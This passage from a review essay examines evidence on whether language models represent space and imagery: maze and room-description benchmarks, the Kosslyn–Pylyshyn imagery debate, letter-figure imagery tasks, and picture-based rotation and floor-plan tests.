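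An and colleagues also tested whether Qwen uses the positions it represents. In the coordinate problems, they replaced middle-layer activations with ones from a different position, and the answers moved towards the end point that the new position implied. Changes near the last layer had little effect. They then used a form of dictionary learning to find individual features that respond to space, and only 12% to 18% of these were shared between one kind of problem and another. So Qwen uses spatial information, but apparently through different mechanisms for each kind of question, whereas the taxi network trained on random walks used one map for every trip.

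A larger model did better at keeping track of a whole scene. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on moving through mazes one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole maze as text, with one token for each square. The model chose the best move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on habits such as going right and down.

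The researchers then tried to reconstruct the maze from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reasoning. A two-layer probe identified about 70% to 76% of the squares, compared with 39% for a linear one. The two-layer probe located the model's position and the goal to within two squares on average, but often missed walls. After the model had written its reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. A plausible explanation is that the model needs the layout to choose a move and can discard much of it afterward.

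The model's moves were right for the reconstructed maze 82.5% of the time and for the real maze slightly more often, at about 87%, so the match with the reconstruction doesn't show that the model navigates by this internal map. The interventions were also inconclusive. Editing a single layer at the tokens where the probe had found the map had no effect. Edits changed the moves only when the researchers made them in all layers at once, and at the tokens for the maze itself or just before the answer. Since the maze stays in the prompt, the model may look up the squares it needs there.

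### The same space in another format

If a model works from the layout of a maze, the way the prompt presents that layout should matter little. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented each maze both as a list of connections, such as "(0,0) connects to (0,1)", and as a grid of characters in which "#" stands for a wall. They tested four commercial models on 50 mazes of each size. The table gives the share of paths that exactly matched the correct solution when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

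| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, grid | 7 × 7, list | 7 × 7, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% |

Three of the four models did far better with the list. Step-by-step reasoning was essential to this improvement. Without it, Gemini solved 8% of the 5 × 5 mazes from the list and Claude solved none.

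A list of connections suits a model that stores links, because the model can find a path by following one entry after another without working out the maze's layout. In the character grid, the model has to recover the connections by lining up characters in different rows.

However, the grid scores may understate the models' abilities. Four quite different models had remarkably similar scores at each grid size, which could mean that something about the format lowered all their scores, such as how the characters correspond to the coordinates in the answer. GPT-OSS-20B handled mazes drawn in characters well when each square was a single token and it had to choose only one move at a time. The maze study therefore shows that these models depend heavily on the format, but it can't show that they have no map.

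Descriptions of rooms show a similar dependence. For *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) had people describe photographs of bedrooms, kitchens and other rooms, and wrote 485 questions about the descriptions. Some descriptions used compass directions and others used the viewpoint of an observer. The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 12 billion weights and a much larger one, DeepSeek-V3.2.

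DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 89% of questions about where things are when the description used compass directions, but only 43% when it used an observer's left and right. Qwen3-8B had the same two scores. Seven of the eight models did better with compass directions, though only 28 questions used an observer's left and right.

Some of the errors come from a shortcut. Seen from above, a person lying on their back with their head to the north is facing the viewer, so their left hand is to the east. Jiang and colleagues found that models often answered west, which is correct for someone standing and facing north and is probably the more common pairing in text.

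Jiang and colleagues also describe changes of perspective as the models' main weakness, but their results only partly support this. Half of the models did better on questions about a change of perspective than on questions about fixed positions. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 86% on the perspective questions and 75% on the fixed-position questions. None of the perspective questions came from descriptions that relied on an observer's viewpoint alone, so the models could usually use compass directions to answer them.

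A larger test found a much sharper drop. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of 100 simulated houses in eight languages. Most were open models with no more than 32 billion weights. The questions ranged from single facts about an object to a complete list of which objects were in or on others. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the simple facts right, but only about 23% of the questions that required a different viewpoint. In every language, the models that could handle the simple facts all scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions.

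People found these questions at least as hard. Pan and colleagues gave a sample to at least three native speakers of each language, who had to answer from the text without taking notes. The speakers scored 0% on viewpoint questions in all eight languages, and about 41% on questions about what changes when someone moves things around. This was a small pilot, and the zero may mean that the viewpoint questions were too hard or too awkward to be informative. But since people failed them too, a model's failure on them isn't evidence that it lacks something people have.

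Pan and colleagues attribute both failures to the limits of working memory. That is plausible for people, who had to remember the description, but less convincing for the models, which still have access to the text when they answer. The models may instead have difficulty with the calculation. Written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on viewpoint questions by 32 percentage points, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.

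### Why relations are easier than distances

Models can be good at relations such as kinship and poor at measured space because the two are combined differently. A daughter's daughter is always a granddaughter, and the few rules of this kind apply to every family in the training text. Three steps left followed by five steps right gives two steps right, but no list of rules can cover every pair of distances. The model has to calculate the result, and small errors at each step add up.

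Storing links instead of coordinates makes this worse, because the model has to follow the whole chain of links after reading the question, and it has only a fixed number of layers to do it. With coordinates, it could find the direction between any two objects by subtracting their positions, however many sentences separate them. Viewpoint questions are especially demanding. To answer "You stand at the desk and face the door. Is the lamp on your left?", a model needs the direction from the desk to the door, the direction from the desk to the lamp, and the angle between them.

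By contrast, when someone moves a cup from the table to the shelf, only one link changes. This fits Pan and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4o scored 32% on viewpoint questions in English, 52% on questions about moved objects and 93% on writing out which objects are in or on others. The tasks are scored differently, so the comparison is rough. It also fits early studies of direction words, in which a large model could work out "right" from "left" without measuring anything.

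Part of the contrast may come from model size and the number of steps rather than from space. Qin and colleagues found reliable inference mainly in models with more than ten billion weights, and they asked about only two relations at a time. An and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion weights and up to ten steps. Smaller models might do just as badly on long family trees, and larger ones might update a position at each step when the text gives distances. Qin and colleagues' second splice could test this directly if the prompts described towns a stated number of kilometres apart instead of people in a family.

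## Imagining shapes described only in words

Stored links between relatives are enough to work out who someone's grandmother is, but some questions seem to require a mental picture. When asked to imagine a capital D given a quarter turn to the left, with a capital J then attached to the middle of its underside, many people say they see an umbrella. Some language models now name figures like this better than the average person, although they receive only the words. Whether this is surprising depends on the format of people's mental images, which psychologists have disputed since the 1970s.

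### Pictures or descriptions

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are *depictive*, or picture-like. Each part of the image stands for a part of the object, and distances within the image match distances within the object. Such an image must show the object at some size and orientation, which a description can leave out. Some visual areas of the brain form maps, in which neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. Kosslyn's main evidence is that most brain-scanning studies of visual imagery find activity in these areas.

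In *Mental imagery*, the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (2002) defended what he called the null hypothesis. It holds that reasoning with images uses the same format as any other reasoning and differs only in its subject matter, which includes how things look. On this account, when asked to imagine a scene, we work out what we would see from what we know. So Shepard and Metzler's subjects may have taken longer over larger angles because they knew that a real object takes longer to turn further.

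Pylyshyn compares this to a box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. Nobody could explain the pattern from the wiring, because the pulses are English words in Morse code and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e, except after c". Regular results in imagery experiments may likewise reflect what people know rather than the format of their images. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn also cites unpublished experiments by Ian Howard in which people tried to catch metal rings falling behind a screen. They acted as if heavier rings fell faster, so Pylyshyn expects imagined objects to fall according to people's beliefs rather than physics.

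Pylyshyn accepts that imagery and vision may share some mechanisms, but he denies that this means mental images are pictures. For example, people's eyes can smoothly follow a real moving object but not an imagined one. Kosslyn answers that imagery starts from memory and works down through the visual system, so it need not reach the low-level processes that control such movements. Pylyshyn also admits that he doesn't really believe images are just like other thoughts, but he complains that nobody has clearly explained how they differ.

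### How the umbrella entered the dispute

In 1985, Chambers and Reisberg showed people ambiguous drawings, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People who had seen only one animal in the drawing never found the other when they pictured it from memory, but they did after drawing the figure on paper. This suggested that a mental image comes with a fixed meaning, as a description does.

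In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) replied with figures built from letters, including the umbrella. Coordinates show why the letters form an umbrella. Suppose the straight stroke of the D runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and its curve bulges out to (1, 1). A quarter turn to the left moves every point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). The stroke now runs along the bottom from (0, 0) to (−2, 0), and the curve rises to (−1, 1), so the D becomes a dome. The J hangs from the middle of the stroke, at (−1, 0), and its hook forms the handle. If the D turned right instead, the curve would hang below the stroke, and the result would look more like a bowl on a bent stem.

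Twelve students worked through this item and five others, guessing the final object after every step. Nobody guessed correctly after the first step. After the second, 3 of 72 guesses were correct, all for an hourglass that needed only one more turn. Finke and colleagues used the students' drawings to check whether they had imagined the right figure. When they had, they named the object 48% of the time overall, and 10 out of 11 times for the umbrella. In a separate experiment with other figures, students who had imagined the wrong figure never named the intended object.

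Finke and colleagues argue that nothing in the meaning of "J" or "sideways D" suggests an umbrella, so people must have used the geometry of the figure. This is a good argument against the view that mental images record only what a thing is. It doesn't show that mental images are pictures, because a list of coordinates contains the same geometry. Their own account of how someone recognizes an A, as two lines that meet at the top with a third joining them partway down, also contains geometry without being a picture.

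Slezak (1991), in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, also objected that Finke and colleagues had described their figures in words and had used letters and plain shapes that didn't initially depict anything. Slezak instead showed people pictures that look like one object upright and a different one after a quarter turn. People easily saw the second object when the picture was physically turned, but not when they turned it in their minds. The umbrella task may therefore be unusually well suited to verbal reasoning, which matters when testing a language model.

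### People without mental images

Between 1% and 4% of people report having no conscious mental images, a condition known as *aphantasia*. They can generally still do imagery tasks, which suggests that these tasks don't require conscious pictures. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, they are at least as accurate as other people on mental rotation tasks, but slower. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes a similar result from a study by Liu and Bartolomeo, who asked people questions such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. People with aphantasia were as accurate as others, but slower on every kind of question except those about spatial layout.

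People with aphantasia may form images without being aware of them, which would be consistent with Kosslyn's theory. They may also use other methods. One person with aphantasia reported relying on a sense of space and movement. Another did as well as other people on a memory task until it required high precision, as one might expect from a substitute method with limited accuracy. Some researchers think that imagining how an object looks and imagining where its parts are depend on separate abilities, and that people with aphantasia lack only the first. The umbrella task mostly requires the second. The results from people with aphantasia therefore show that many of these tasks can be done without conscious pictures, but they don't show which format these people use instead.

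### Sixty figures made of letters

Language models add a new kind of subject to the dispute, because they work mainly with text. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave models 60 sets of instructions like the one for the umbrella. Twelve sets came from the 1989 study. McCarty and Morales wrote the other 48 so that models could not have memorized most of the answers. Each set has two to four steps. In one new set, two lowercase o's touch side by side, a third sits on top in the middle, and a v touches the bottom. The result could be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream.

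For comparison, 100 adults each did 15 of the sets. They heard recorded instructions, so that printed letters would not influence the shapes they imagined, and they were not allowed to draw. They could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

Because many figures have several reasonable names, McCarty and Morales asked 376 other people to rate the answers. These raters saw a drawing of the correct final figure and judged how well it represented each name, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). They gave high ratings to literal answers that don't identify a new object, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. To correct for this, McCarty and Morales also rated every answer themselves and averaged the two sets of ratings. Half of each score therefore comes from the people who designed the items and knew the intended answers.

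The table gives the average scores. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model and the human participants were really equally good.

| Subject | Average score | p-value against people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | below .0001 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | .0004 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | below .0001 |
| o3 | 3.13 | .0067 |
| People | 2.85 | – |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 | .673 |
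| o4-mini | 2.66 | .441 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | .590 |

With 18 comparisons, some small p-values would turn up by chance, so McCarty and Morales lowered the usual threshold of .05 to .05/18, or about .0028. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro meet this threshold, but the result for o3 doesn't, although a caption in the paper describes the whole o3 family as significantly better than people. The p-values are probably also too small, because the test treats every answer as independent even though o3's score combines three attempts at the same 60 items and each person contributed up to 15 answers.

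Older and cheaper models did much worse than people, as did all four open models. Qwen 3 had the lowest score, 1.58, and Qwen 3 VL, a version that also accepts images, scored 1.99. The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

The human average of 2.85 is also a modest standard, slightly below "moderately". People had to hold the figure in their heads, while reasoning models could write notes. People with more vivid mental imagery did no better than others, and one participant who reported having none had the fifth-highest score of the 100.

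*Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* (McCarty and Morales, 2026), a follow-up, shows that people and models can have similar averages yet make radically different mistakes on many items. Models tended to agree with one another more than people did, but raters often preferred individual people's answers. Some figures also led to systematic misreadings. For example, a balloon with a string and a bow looks like a stick person if the proportions are wrong. That mistake is possible even when every part is connected correctly, which recalls the finding that language models often handle relations better than distances.

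### Guessing from the parts

A model might name the object without working out what the figure looks like. Three circles and a v suggest ice cream to anyone who has seen or read about the usual icon. Only a limited number of familiar objects are easy to build from letters, and a guess that happens to resemble the figure also earns credit on the rating scale.

McCarty and Morales reply that circles appear in drawings of many things and that some of their items are unusual, such as a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. They add that no model solved all 12 of the original items, which suggests that models weren't simply recalling published answers. These are reasonable points against memorization, but they don't show how well a model could score by clever guessing. The 1989 study measured this by asking for a guess after each step, but McCarty and Morales dropped that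 part of the procedure.

Restoring it would help, though a model could still guess from the full list after the last letter. A stricter control would give the model the same letters without saying how to turn or join them, then score its answers against the real figures. Only the improvement over that baseline would be evidence that the model used the geometry. Researchers could also change a single instruction. A model that still answers "umbrella" when the D turns to the right is probably relying on the parts alone. They could also ask for a drawing in coordinates or code and check whether correct names go with correct drawings, as they did for the students.

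GPT-5 scored higher with more reasoning, which is some evidence against simple guessing, because an association between circles and ice cream should not need much reasoning. It scored 2.04 with minimal reasoning, 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high. High reasoning clearly beat low and minimal, but the difference between medium and high was not statistically significant.

Longer reasoning could still help a model guess by letting it think of more candidates and compare each with the instructions. Chambers and Reisberg had raised a similar objection to an experiment in which people turned an N in their minds and recognized a Z. They suggested that people could have gone through the alphabet until a letter fitted. Finke and colleagues answered that even this method requires knowing enough geometry to tell when two shapes match. Likewise, a language model that checks its guesses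 properly must represent something about how the parts fit together.

### Simulation or calculation

A model that writes out its reasoning can record the figure after each instruction, as it can record a chess position after each move. For the umbrella, it might write "flat side down, curve on top" or calculate coordinates that represent the figure. Either would count as mental simulation in the broad sense, since the model applies each change to a stored figure and uses the result in the next step.

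Calculating the new coordinates would still differ from what Shepard and Metzler's subjects seemed to do, because the formula for a quarter turn goes straight from the old position to the new one without passing through the angles in between. A half turn is just as easy, because it only reverses the sign of both coordinates. For a model that calculates this way, a turn of 37 degrees should be harder than one of 180, because it requires sines and cosines. For a model that imagines the figure turning gradually, the number of reasoning tokens should rise with the angle. The published examples in *Artificial Phantasia* use only quarter turns and mirror images, and the scores are for final answers, so they can't distinguish these methods.

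*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) argues that continuous rotation is hard to express in separate words, though a model can write coordinates instead. The paper's tests use pictures, so a model has to extract the shape before rotating it. A model asked to imagine a capital D can start from what it has already learned about the letter, so success with letters may not extend to less familiar shapes or whole scenes. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), text models' accuracy on a 90-degree mental rotation task ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model.

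### Three explanations for the models' success

McCarty and Morales consider whether models use descriptions learned entirely from text, descriptions enriched by training on images, or internal pictures. They think internal pictures are unlikely, partly because image generators are poor at combining parts as instructed. Having to generate an image at each step lowered o3's score from 3.13 to 2.77 and made no significant difference to the scores of two weaker models.

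That result is weak evidence against internal pictures, because a bad drawing can mislead a model whatever format it normally uses. Good drawings help people. In one of the 1989 experiments, students who had imagined the right figure but missed the intended object recognized it in their own drawings 83% of the time. A model could also have something picture-like in its activations without running an image generator. Kosslyn's definition suggests testing whether distances between the parts of a figure correspond to distances in the activations that represent them. Researchers would need access to the activations of a model that is good at the task, but the best performers here were all closed models.

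*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) tests visual creativity with tasks such as fusing two concepts into one image or transforming an object while keeping it recognizable. Written answers alone can't show whether a model uses a picture-like format for these tasks, because it could write an excellent plan for the image without one.

Spatial information can also be stored as numbers rather than as pictures or sentences. In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) added a workspace to Qwen3-1.7B, a small text-only model. The workspace stores each object's position, rotation and size, along with 32 numbers that encode its outline. The model creates and moves objects by updating these numbers, and it loses access to the original text before it answers. On 200 problems that described layouts only through relations such as "left of", it answered every yes-or-no question correctly.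 Accuracy fell to about 50%, chance level, when the researchers erased or scrambled the workspace.

Some of that drop was inevitable, because the model had no other source of information. The high score is more informative, because it shows that the workspace contained what the model needed to answer. A similar edit to GPT-5's internal record of the umbrella, if it has one, would be much better evidence of imagery than its score. But Magnan and Kozlowski built the workspace and trained the model to use it, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a format.

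Their experiment also gives some evidence about what text teaches. They trained the model on 2,840 nouns, each matched to one of about 50 outlines, and then tested it on 32 other nouns, including "croissant" and "crayon". It produced the right basic outline for 74% of the new nouns, compared with 98% of those it had trained on. For the new nouns, it had to use similarities between words that it had learned from text, such as whatever connects "croissant" with words for other curved things. It could not produce shapes outside the set of outlines, such as a heart or a spoon.

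These results don't show that training on text alone was enough for the models that beat people at naming figures. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro also trained on images, so they could have learned from pictures what a D or an umbrella looks like. The text-only models in the study all did badly, but they were also weaker in general, so this doesn't show that images are necessary. The closest to a fair comparison is between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 VL, and their difference was not statistically significant (p = .109).

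Training on images may help a model with tasks that contain no images. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that removing a direction associated with vision-language training from the activations of Qwen3-VL-32B reduced the model's accuracy on easy mental rotation problems written as text from 78% to 23%. The paper cautions that unfinished answers may account for part of the drop.

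## Rotating objects and reconstructing spaces from pictures

A model that turns a D and a J into an umbrella can start from what it has learned about the letters. When given a photograph, it has to work out the shape of an object or the layout of a room before it can rotate or move anything. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* suggests that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind text-only reasoning but is improving rapidly. Researchers disagree about whether models that can process images can also simulate the objects and spaces in them.

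### Three ways to get a picture question wrong

A typical mental rotation item shows a stack of small cubes next to three other stacks, A, B and C. Two of these are the original stack seen from another angle, and the model has to find the one that isn't.

A viewpoint item shows a room and describes some movements. Suppose a photograph shows a lamp three metres ahead, and the instructions are to turn right and walk three metres. If you start at (0, 0) facing north, the lamp is at (0, 3). You end at (3, 0) facing east, with the lamp three metres west and three metres north of you, so it is behind you to the left.

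A model can fail at such items in three ways:

- **Perception:** it misses a half-hidden cube, or places the lamp five metres away.
- **Transformation:** it sees the scene correctly but wrongly predicts how the stack looks after a quarter turn, or forgets that north is now on its left.
- **Tracking:** it handles each movement properly but loses its place after several of them.

A model can give the same wrong answer because it misperceived the scene, rotated an object incorrectly, or lost track of a series of movements. To find the cause, researchers remove one difficulty at a time. They give the model exact coordinates so it doesn't have to perceive the scene, let software do the rotation, or vary the number of movements to measure how much tracking matters. The cause matters because a model that only misperceives the scene may still be a good simulator.

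### Drawing while reasoning

Some models can generate images in the middle of their reasoning, as a person might make a sketch. If words are a poor format for space, this should help. Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, tested the idea on five kinds of puzzle:

- **Form Board:** choose the pieces that together fill a silhouette.
- **Hinge Folding:** choose an angle for each hinge so that a chain of polygons folds into a given shape.
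- **Paper Fold:** predict the pattern of holes after someone folds a sheet, punches it and unfolds it.
- **Rush Hour:** move other cars out of the way so that a red one can leave a crowded car park.
- **Sliding Puzzle:** restore a scrambled picture by sliding its tiles into a gap.

Each puzzle comes in five levels of difficulty, set by the number of steps in the solution. Zeller and colleagues wanted puzzles that are hard to put into words, so the cars in their version of Rush Hour stand at odd angles instead of on a grid. They object that several earlier benchmarks use grids, which are easy to write out as text, and that many of the tasks take only one step. Their examples include SPACE, a 2024 benchmark of spatial cognition by Ramakrishnan and colleagues.

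Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, but at the hardest level every model scored at or below chance. Except on Form Board, most of the other models could not reliably beat chance even on one-step puzzles, so they were struggling even when there were no earlier steps to keep track of.

On Rush Hour, the image-generating versions of Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5 did no better than the text-only versions, and often did worse. The comparison is imperfect because these are separate models, rather than one model tested with and without image generation. Two video generators, which had to show the solution as a video, never beat chance.

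Another method, Mirage, lets a model insert picture-like activations into its reasoning without generating an image. After fine-tuning on 200 puzzles per level, a model using Mirage beat the others at the second and third levels, but its accuracy fell almost to chance at the fifth. Fine-tuning the same model on text alone worked nearly as well.

To find out whether the models could solve Rush Hour at all, Zeller and colleagues described the car park in numbers, listing each car's position, size, orientation and direction of travel. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 then did about as well as people who saw the picture. Both models could evidently work out which cars would collide and plan around them, so their main difficulty was with the pictures. However, the human group was only five PhD students, two of whom had helped lead the study, and they had to answer as fast as they could.

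More reasoning did not make up for poor perception. At high reasoning settings, GPT-5.1 wrote about 13 times as many tokens on the picture version of Rush Hour, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 had improved a good deal with more reasoning on the letter puzzles, where the instructions were in words.

Bad drawings explain only part of the failure. When the researchers replaced the models' own drawings with correct ones, the two Gemini image models did far better on Form Board. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, they only caught up with the text-only versions, and on the remaining puzzles they still did not reliably beat chance. So the models often failed to use even a correct picture.

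The drawings also matched the written answers surprisingly poorly. Zeller and colleagues compared the moves implied by a model's drawings with the moves in its text. Even at the easiest level of Rush Hour, about half of the puzzles solved in the drawings or the text were solved in only one of them. If a model were using its drawings to think, the two should mostly agree.

People took longer on harder puzzles, just as Shepard and Metzler's subjects took longer on larger angles, but Gemini 3 used no more tokens at the fifth level than at the third. This is some evidence that it wasn't simulating the moves one by one. However, stopping early would produce the same pattern, and many of the failed answers did stop too soon.

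### Letting software do the turning

In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a tool that stored a three-dimensional copy of each cube stack and could rotate it. The model could write a command such as "left:30", receive a picture of the stack turned by 30 degrees, and then send another command. The researchers required at least five rounds because GPT-5.2 otherwise tended to answer immediately.

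The test had 40 items, and guessing would get a third of them right. The table includes a human score from an earlier study of the same task.

| Who answered, and how | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, without the tool | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, turning the stacks step by step | 50% to 62.5% over ten runs |
| GPT-5.2, told to view a full 360-degree turn | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with a "reset" command | 85% to 97.5%, depending on the prompt |

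One item is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the best of the ten runs solved only five more items than GPT-5.2 solved without the tool. GPT-5.4, a later model, scored 45% to 52%.

The reset command made the task much easier by putting every stack into a standard position, in which identical stacks produce identical pictures. GPT-5.2 then only had to spot the picture that differed, and it nearly always could. It could therefore recognize a match, but it seldom managed to turn two stacks into matching positions.

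To do that, a model has to see how the orientations of two stacks differ. Hayashi and Hirata tested this by showing GPT-5.2 two pictures of an object, the second taken after a 15-degree turn, and asking which way it had turned. The model identified one of six directions correctly, and that may have been luck, since it answered "right" four times. When the object had turned down, the model answered "up" because the top was visible, confusing what the picture showed with how the object had moved.

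In another test, a model using the tool had up to 12 rounds to line up one stack with another, and it succeeded for 14 of 80 pairs. VGGT, a network trained to work out camera positions from images, found the correct rotation for 41 of the same pairs. VGGT is also a transformer, so the standard design of language models doesn't rule out this ability. Hayashi and Hirata think general-purpose models lack the right training.

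They conclude that the models' main problem is perceiving depth and motion, since the tool stores and turns the objects for them. But the model still has to do part of the transformation itself, because it must predict what a turn will do to choose a useful one. The 360-degree condition weakens this objection, because it requires no such choice and the score was still only 52.5%. That figure comes from a single run, though, and a full turn around one axis may never show the stack from the angle that matches.

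The same researchers asked four image generators to show an object turned 30 degrees to the left. All four returned the original picture unchanged. This is consistent with an inability to transform objects, but an image generator may also fail to make an edit that the language model connected to it could describe correctly.

Hayashi and Hirata also say that even a child could solve the rotation items without much difficulty, which is hard to believe given that people scored 79%. GPT-5.2 did worse than people, but the difference was between mediocre and fairly good performance.

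### Keeping track of a room

The cube stacks involve one object at a time. *From Perception to Simulation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on whole rooms with MentalGrid, a benchmark of 3,356 questions about simulated homes and offices. A model gets several pictures from a camera that turns on the spot, then a written list of movements by the viewer or by objects in the room, but no new pictures.

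This task puts the walker from the opening example in a furnished room. The state consists of the walker's position and heading and the position of every object. Each movement changes either a position or a heading, so the researchers can compute the correct state after every step. They ask about distances and directions before the first movement, partway through, or after the last one.

| | Before any movement | After the last movement | Partway through | Average |
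|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.8% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0% | 65.4% | 47.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 | 53.6% | 38.4% | 59.7% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.9% | 41.2% | 25.6% | 36.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of any model, 58.93%, about 16 points below people. Half of that gap was already there before anything moved, when the only task was to read the layout from the pictures. People did at least as well after the movements as before them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did no worse on questions about the final state than on those about the initial layout, but it scored 29 points below people on questions about the steps in between.

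It seems odd that a model could work out where everything ends up without working out where it was on the way. One explanation is that some questions about the intermediate steps are about how a distance or direction changed, so the model needs two correct states instead of one. Chance may also play a part, since people, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 were scored on only 50 questions of each kind, and GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern, scoring lowest on the final state.

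To separate perception from simulation, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, an overhead map or a list of exact coordinates instead of the pictures. Its answers about the unchanged room improved substantially, and its answers after a few movements improved a little. The advantage shrank as the list of movements grew, until the model did no better with exact coordinates than with the pictures. Its main problem therefore shifted from perceiving the room to tracking the movements as the sequences got longer.

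This may not hold for larger models. In Rush Hour, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 could plan several moves ahead when given coordinates, although those puzzles took at most five steps. Similarly, in the experiments with families and rooms described in words, small models had trouble with sequences that larger ones could follow.

Li and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion weights, SpatialWalker, on 16,000 examples. It learned first to locate objects and then to work out the effects of movements, and training ended with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. SpatialWalker improved on its starting model by an average of 33.8% and overtook Gemini 3 Flash, but its average gain on other spatial benchmarks was only 4.9%. So a small model can learn this task quite well, but most of what it learns may be specific to this type of question.

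### Floor plans and furniture in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 are far ahead of those in the experiments on rotation and movement. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* has models draw floor plans of 50 apartments, one after another, from about 20 photographs of each. A model has to recognize when two photographs show the same room, work out where each door leads, and fit the rooms together. A score of 0 means the plan is no better than a random one, and 1 means it is perfect.

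GPT-5.5, which scores 0.362, was among the leaders when the test came out in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on MentalGrid, scores 0.265. By late October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 0.497, Claude Opus 5.5 0.512, and Gemini 4 Carbon 0.586, which equals the human score. Humans were scored on only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie is approximate.

Half of the score depends on the number of connections found in both the model's plan and the real apartment, divided by the number found in either. Suppose the hall opens onto the kitchen, bathroom, bedroom and living room. A plan that gets the first three right but connects the living room to the kitchen instead shares three connections with the real apartment, out of five in total, which gives 0.6.

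Another 45% of the score depends on the number of rooms, the number of doors and how the doors are distributed, and the last 5% depends on orientation. No part of the score measures room sizes, although the models are supposed to draw them. A mirror image of the correct plan also gets full credit, whereas Shepard and Metzler's subjects had to tell mirror images apart. The score therefore measures how well a model draws a diagram of which rooms connect, rather than a map to scale. Language models were already better at relations than at distances when they worked from text.

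Models have improved even faster at spotting mistakes in assembled IKEA furniture. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a large improvement. The models compare the instruction manual with photographs of furniture that someone has deliberately assembled wrongly. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model in November 2025 identified 28% of the errors, and GPT-6 Astra identifies about 80%. A Chinese news brief, DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, reports that the test used 60 photographs and that GPT-6 Astra's median time was about three minutes. With so few photographs, the 80% could easily be off by ten points, but the rise from 28% is much larger than that.

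Following an assembly as it happens is a different task. In *Flat-Pack Bench*, Chetan, Cai and colleagues (2026) ask questions about videos of people building furniture, such as which connection they made first. 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together* reports that people got more than 94% right and the best AI system about 41%. The systems included GPT-5, which is much older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result is weak evidence about the gap today. It does show that a model could be good at inspecting a finished shelf and still be unable to follow how someone built it.

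The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which do not appear on Andon Labs' October list, comes mainly from robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) credits these two models with much of the recent progress in robot control. On five benchmarks, the best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts at 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. General language models now hold the top two places in the company's ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots, though most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. Moving a robot's hand to the right place takes a good deal of spatial skill, but the scores also depend on other things, such as how firmly the hand grips.

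### Answering without looking

A model can score well on a spatial test without using the pictures. Suppose the question is which object is closest to the desk, and the options are a chair, a fridge, a bath and a bed. Anyone can choose the chair without seeing the room, and so can a model that has read millions of descriptions of rooms. Training on a benchmark's own questions could also teach a model which answers tend to be right.

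One way to test whether a model relies on the pictures is to remove them and ask the same questions again. If the score barely falls, the pictures contributed little. Flat-Pack Bench ran a version of this check on people, replacing the videos with still images. Accuracy fell by more than 50%, 101.5 The Fox reports, so people could not answer most of the questions from common sense and a few stills. A model might still find patterns in the wording that people overlook, so each model needs the same check.

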